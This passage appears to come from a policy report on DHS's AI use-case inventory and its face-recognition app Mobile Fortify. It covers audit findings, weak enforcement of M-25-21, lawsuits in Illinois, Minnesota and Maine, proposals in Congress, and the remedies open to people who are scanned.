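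A leaked manual can reveal functions that an inventory entry leaves out, as the guide to ELITE did with the tool's map and confidence scores. The inventory can also be the better source when two documents disagree. Just Security analyzed the 2024 edition and found that many entries added to what DHS had published in its privacy documents and cleared up inconsistencies in the previous inventory.

### Comparing versions of the inventory

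When DHS deletes an entry, the new version doesn't show the deletion, so readers can find it only by comparing versions. DHS keeps its inventories for 2022 to 2024 in an online library, and the Tech Policy Press tracker compares the January inventory with the July 2025 revision. DHS numbers its entries, such as DHS-185 for a social media monitoring tool called Babel in the 2024 edition. A reader can match entries by number, then match the rest by agency and name, and look at whatever remains. Some of the unmatched entries will be tools that DHS has only renamed.

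FedScoop found that DHS deleted the entry for AskTSA in the June update without explanation. The tool, in use since December 2024, sorted customers' questions and summarised their concerns for TSA staff. If TSA had simply stopped using it, DHS should have marked the entry as retired. DHS may have merged the entry with another, or moved it to the list of office uses, since sorting questions is a lot like sorting email. AskTSA posed little danger, but a reader of the June update alone would have had just as little chance of noticing the deletion of a face-scanning app.

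Also, a tool listed as "retired" may not be one that DHS used and then stopped using. The label covers the Hurricane Score, which ICE used for years, but also a CBP tool for developing source code that had been in pre-deployment and had no start date, so it's possible that nobody ever used it. Shah found that DHS had ended some of the uses marked "retired" in the 2024 edition but had taken others off the list because it decided they were not AI. Staff may still have the same software in those cases.

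Shah suspects that many supposedly retired programmes are still running, and mentions GOST, a social media tool that DHS listed as retired in 2022. The article doesn't include evidence for this, and Just Futures Law campaigns against the use of such tools, so the claim is best treated as a lead. Contract records are one way to check it. If DHS kept buying new licences after the retirement date, the "retired" label would be doubtful.

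### Why GAO and Just Security can both be right

GAO reportedly found the required information in the January inventory. Eight months later, in October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford criticised the inventory in Just Security. According to EconoTimes, they argue that it does not give the public enough detail to judge the risks and effects of particular systems.

The two findings are compatible because GAO was checking whether the information was present, not whether it was useful. In January, ICE answered "in-progress" to the question about testing Mobile Fortify. That is a valid answer in a required field, but it doesn't show how often the app names the wrong person.

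Levinson-Waldman and Stafford make a stronger charge, that DHS and ICE fall short of the Trump administration's own standards. This seems to contradict GAO, but M-25-21 requires more than a complete inventory. DHS broke one of the memo's other rules in the June update, when it downgraded CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers without a reason. That update came months after GAO's review, so the January inventory could have been complete even if the department fell short later.

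*Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) goes further, calling the AI that DHS uses in immigration enforcement "largely untested, undisclosed, and unreviewed". The audits support only part of this. "Undisclosed" was fair for Mobile Fortify and ELITE until January 2026, but is too strong for a department that now lists 51 entries for ICE alone. "Untested" fits Mobile Fortify as of January better than the Hurricane Score, though ICE published no test results for either.

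GAO can check DHS's inventory only against what OMB requires. The entry for Mobile Fortify gives no error rate, so if the January inventory had all the required information, OMB does not require one. DHS could pass the same check every year without the public learning how often the app is wrong.

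## Who can enforce the rules and stop a tool

GAO and the inspector general can recommend changes, but they can't order DHS to stop using a tool. DHS, the White House, the courts and Congress can stop one. None of them has stopped Mobile Fortify, which DHS still listed as deployed in its June update.

### OMB

M-25-21 leaves it to DHS to discontinue a tool that lacks the required safeguards, and sets no fines or other penalties. But OMB can ask for the compliance records and receives notice of waivers, so it can notice a breach and tell DHS to comply. It also has financial leverage, because it prepares the president's budget and releases approved funds to agencies in stages.

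No OMB order to stop a DHS tool appears in press coverage of the January inventory and the June update. OMB may have pressed the department in private, but a public order against Mobile Fortify would be surprising, since OMB's director reports to the president and the app supports the president's deportation campaign.

### The offices inside DHS

The Chief AI Officer could label ELITE high-impact at any time, or refuse to waive a safeguard for Mobile Fortify, but works for the secretary who runs the immigration operations.

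DHS privacy officers review new systems before launch, but for Mobile Fortify they accepted existing documents instead of requiring new ones. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reviewed records showing that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. Without a central review, the people who check a tool are more likely to work for the agency that wants to use it.

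The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties is supposed to investigate complaints and advise on policy. DHS used to rely on it to show that its AI complied with civil rights rules, but Hendrix writes that the Trump administration has "severely diminished" the office.

DHS set its department-wide limits on face recognition in Directive 026-11, issued in 2023. The directive required bias testing and oversight by the privacy and civil rights offices, and it let US citizens opt out of face recognition for purposes other than law enforcement. It also barred officers from taking enforcement action based on a face match alone. DHS rescinded it on or before 14 February 2025, according to a complaint by Illinois and Chicago described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Officers began using Mobile Fortify about three months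 later.

The opt-out would not have helped anyone scanned on the street, because ICE's scans are law enforcement. The other two rules would have mattered more. Bias testing might have shown DHS whether the app misidentifies some groups more often, which M-25-21 doesn't explicitly require it to find out. The woman in Oregon whom the app misidentified could have cited the rule against relying on a match alone. But the directive was only an internal policy, so DHS could cancel it without asking Congress or a court.

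### Why plaintiffs don't sue over the inventory

A person ICE wrongly detained can't sue just because the Mobile Fortify entry had "in-progress" where a test result should have been. A plaintiff needs a law that provides a right to sue. M-25-21 is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the rest, and courts rarely let private people enforce such instructions. Trump's 2020 order on AI includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Advancing American AI Act doesn't let private people sue over a missing or false entry either.

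The nearest alternative is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by a final agency action ask a court to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary. A policy of scanning people in the street is easier to challenge this way than an inventory entry, because plaintiffs can argue that Congress never authorised the policy. An entry only describes a tool, and correcting it would not free anyone or delete a photograph. Plaintiffs can also rely on the Constitution, mainly the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures and the First Amendment's protection of speech.

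The inventory can still serve as evidence, because government lawyers could hardly deny ICE's own answers about unfinished testing.

Plaintiffs who want a court to stop a practice must also show that it is likely to harm them in the future. This is part of the rule on standing, meaning who has the right to bring a case, and a scan last winter does not satisfy it. Judges in Illinois and Minnesota both ruled against the plaintiffs largely for this reason. (Lawsuits over apps that the public uses to track ICE officers are a separate matter. They concern the free speech of the apps' makers and users, not ICE's own tools.)

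### Illinois and Chicago

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, ICE, CBP and the Border Patrol on 12 January 2026 over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration operation that had begun in the Chicago area in September 2025. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has sections on a "Biometric Scanning Policy", roving patrols, warrantless arrests and riot control weapons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, the plaintiffs claimed that the agencies exceeded the powers Congress gave them, broke the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

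The plaintiffs argued that Congress allows DHS to collect biometrics inside the country only after it has started deportation proceedings against someone, and that agents in Illinois scanned people's faces before they had any legal basis to hold them. Biometric Update recounts several incidents from the complaint. In Aurora, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers near a high school. One said he was a citizen but had no ID, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" In Chicago, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, put him in an unmarked vehicle and scanned his face, then released him after confirming that he was a citizen.

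Castillo notes that the plaintiffs also cited Illinois's strict privacy laws, including its Biometric Information Privacy Act. States generally can't regulate federal officers carrying out federal duties, so these laws probably help the case more by showing which state policies the scans override than by restricting the officers directly.

DHS called the suit "baseless". In court, the government argued that Illinois and Chicago faced no "real and immediate" threat of future harm, according to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head by exposing means to* (2026). Judge Sara Ellis agreed and dismissed the case on 30 November 2026, more than ten months after the filing. Ellis wrote that by the time the plaintiffs sued, the operation "had largely died down" and the administration had turned to Minnesota. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation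 Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that a feared return of agents in 2026 never reached the earlier scale.

The ruling does not decide whether the face scans were lawful. The plaintiffs have until 1 February 2027 to refile, and Ellis urged them to focus on policies "to which they can point to active enforcement" on the day they file (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). Face scanning might suit that advice better than the rest of the complaint, because ICE's officers carry the app all year, even after a surge of agents ends. Illinois would still need evidence of current scans in the state and of harm to the state itself, since a state usually can't sue the federal government on its residents' behalf.

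The filing date also matters because if plaintiffs have standing when they sue and the government stops the practice later, the government has to show that it won't start again. Ellis noted that the government had not tried to meet this heavy burden. It didn't need to, because the plaintiffs had sued too late.

### The Minnesota stops

Three US citizens, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union and others, sued on 15 January 2026, during the Minneapolis operation. They alleged that officers stopped people because of their race or ethnicity, detained them without reasonable suspicion and arrested them without probable cause. The case includes one of the few detailed court findings on a forced face scan, although the plaintiffs did not challenge the use of face recognition.

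Mubashir Hussen, a citizen since 2019, went out for lunch on 9 December 2025 and ran when an ICE officer got out of an SUV near him. Officers handcuffed him while he told them he was a citizen. They tried to scan his face in the vehicle, but he refused. They then took him to an ICE office and forced him to submit to a scan, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026). He was able to show a photo of his passport card there, and officers then told him to walk the roughly seven miles back in freezing weather. The officer who chased him said in a written statement that Hussen had ignored requests for his name and ID. The judge found Hussen more credible, partly because the officer claimed not to have seen anyone hold a document up to the SUV's windscreen, while a bystander's video shows a man doing so.

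The government denied having unlawful policies and argued that the plaintiffs weren't entitled to any relief, according to Law360's *Hussen et al v. Noem et al* (2026). It cross-examined their witnesses but called none of its own. On 9 March, the judge found that the agencies had "likely maintained unconstitutional policies" but refused to order them to stop, because the operation had shrunk so much that the plaintiffs could not show they were about to be harmed again. So suing during an operation, which Illinois had not done, may not be enough if the operation winds down before the judge rules.

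The plaintiffs have since asked the court to dismiss the suit and filed claims for compensation with DHS. The court's findings were preliminary and would not have bound it at a trial, so the ACLU of Minnesota slightly overstates them when it says the court "found that federal immigration agents had applied unconstitutional policies".

### The Maine observers

The Maine case is about people who watch and film ICE. Two residents sued on 23 February 2026, and two more joined in April. An agent who filmed one of them, Colleen Fagan, told her, "We have a nice little database", according to Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). All four say that agents scanned their faces or collected other data on them because they had observed immigration operations. They argue, in claims that all rest on the First Amendment, that this is retaliation and deters lawful speech. They want to represent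 everyone in Maine whose data the agencies have collected for the same reason.

DHS replied that there is "NO database of 'domestic terrorists'" in a statement quoted in OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026). In court, its lawyers said that a few officers had made empty threats contrary to DHS policy. Judge John Woodcock refused to issue an emergency order on 23 March. He thought the request was too broad but wrote that the case raised serious constitutional issues that the court should take more time to consider.

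The two sides then exchanged evidence about agents on only two of the 24 ICE teams in the Maine operation. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that this evidence disproves the government's account. They say an agent created a record on Carlyn Williams in an investigative database, and that border officers later detained Williams and her spouse because of it. A witness for DHS testified that threatening to label an observer a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique. If the motion describes the testimony fairly, the threats are hard to blame on a few agents acting against policy.

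The motion is stronger on photographs and records than on face matching. The plaintiffs say agents "routinely collect images of observers' faces and license plates", but taking a picture doesn't prove that anyone ran it through an app. They have a stronger claim to standing than the Illinois and Minnesota plaintiffs, because a database record can cause trouble at the border long after an operation ends. The government has moved to dismiss the case. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists filings up to 16 October, none of which is a ruling on either motion.

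### Suits over individual arrests

Standing is easier to prove for someone whom officers keep detaining. Leonardo Garcia Venegas, a US-born construction worker in Alabama, says immigration officers have detained him three times since May 2025. Lawrence (2026) reports in *JUST IN*, a personal newsletter, that a federal judge let his claims under the Administrative Procedure Act go ahead on 2 September 2026. He can now demand DHS records and question officers under oath.

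Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a false face recognition match. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

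The same principle should apply to ICE, but suing an ICE officer personally is much harder. A federal statute lets people sue state and local officials for violating the Constitution, but no such statute covers federal officers, and the Supreme Court has blocked nearly all such suits against them. Local police who make immigration arrests under a 287(g) agreement count as federal officers for this purpose. Someone wrongly arrested by a local officer who used a face-scanning app could have a good claim if the officer was looking for a fraud suspect, but a much weaker one if the officer was working for ICE.

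### Congress

Congress could ban a tool or forbid DHS to spend money on it. So far its members have mostly written letters. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify and asked about its policies for the app, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports. ICE had no legal duty to comply or answer. A congressional committee can force an agency to produce documents, but normally only if the majority party agrees, and Republicans have had the majority in both chambers.

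Questions from Congress have at least produced information, such as Secretary Mullin's admission about face recognition at protests.

Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee have backed the Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act, which would restrict Mobile Fortify and Mobile Identify. The bill has not become law, and if it doesn't before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

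Congress greatly increased ICE's funds in its budget law of July 2025. Castillo and Hendrix both connect the law with the growth of surveillance, but neither describes any condition on face recognition. Much of the money is available for several years, so a condition in a single year's budget would have less effect unless Congress wrote it to cover those funds too.

### Ban, suspicion rule or present rules

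The nine senators and a coalition led by EPIC (2025) want ICE to stop using the app. In a letter to the DHS privacy chief, the coalition called the practice "dangerous, ripe for abuse". They object to the app's errors, especially for people of colour, and to its effect on privacy and free speech. Better software would weaken the objection about errors but strengthen the one about free speech, because an app that never failed could name everyone at a protest. A ban on field use would end the quick checks that can spare people like Gutierrez a trip to an ICE office.

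Illinois and Chicago object to scans of people whom officers have no individual reason to suspect. A rule could require officers to have a warrant or reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a person is breaking the law. A reasonable suspicion rule would still let officers scan someone they had lawfully stopped. Without either requirement, many of the people scanned could be citizens. According to the Minnesota ruling, about 4,000 of the state's 76,000 people of Somali descent are not citizens. If officers scanned 1,000 people from this group at random, about 947 would be citizens, and some of the other 53 would be in the country lawfully.

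Officers can often find a reason that satisfies such a rule, which weakens it. The officer who chased Hussen said he suspected him because Hussen ran after noticing ICE badges.

A warrant is impractical for scanning a stranger who may walk away in a minute. It makes more sense for searches of stored data. Castillo reports that privacy advocates want the government to get one before using location data bought from brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant to get such data from phone companies. ICE's lawyers argue that buying it from other vendors is different. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close that gap. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The bill could also become relevant to Mobile Fortify, because 404 Media found documents suggesting the app may soon include brokers' data.

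DHS defends continued use under the present rules. It has a serious legal argument, since the Supreme Court said in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world. Critics can reply that a passer-by who sees a face doesn't learn the person's name and immigration history, and that the court recognised in *Carpenter* that a large database can reveal much more. None of the three lawsuits has settled which argument is right for face scans.

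Requiring officers to have suspicion before they scan someone's face looks easiest to justify on the public evidence. Officers could still run a quick check on people they already have grounds to stop, but the rule would end the scans most likely to involve citizens.

### What a scanned person can do

Refusing a scan may only delay it, as it did for Hussen. Afterwards, the options depend on what happened:

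| Situation | Option | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICE is still holding the person | Ask a federal court for release through a habeas corpus petition | Usually needs a lawyer quickly, and ICE has violated many court orders |
| ICE tries to deport someone after a wrong match | Contest identity or citizenship in immigration court, where the government must prove that the person is not a citizen | The person may remain in detention meanwhile |
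| Officers wrongly arrested or injured someone | File a claim for money with DHS under the Federal Tort Claims Act, within two years | Can't stop the tool, and the person can sue only after DHS rejects the claim or six months pass |
| Someone wants to know what DHS holds | Request the records under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act | DHS can withhold many law enforcement records |
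| Border officers keep stopping someone | Apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program | DHS may not disclose the reason for the stops |

Citizens and permanent residents can also ask DHS to correct a record under the Privacy Act, but DHS can exempt law enforcement files from this requirement too. Nobody has a clear right to have a photograph deleted before the 15 years are up.

A person could also ask ICE for Mobile Fortify's appeal process, if ICE has finished setting one up. A complaint to the civil rights office or the inspector general is free and creates a record, but neither office can award compensation.

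All these steps are easier for someone who can show that a scan took place. Officers may not mention the scan, so it helps to write down the time, the place, the officers' agency and any badge numbers, and to keep any video. With those details, a lawyer can ask for the record of that specific search.
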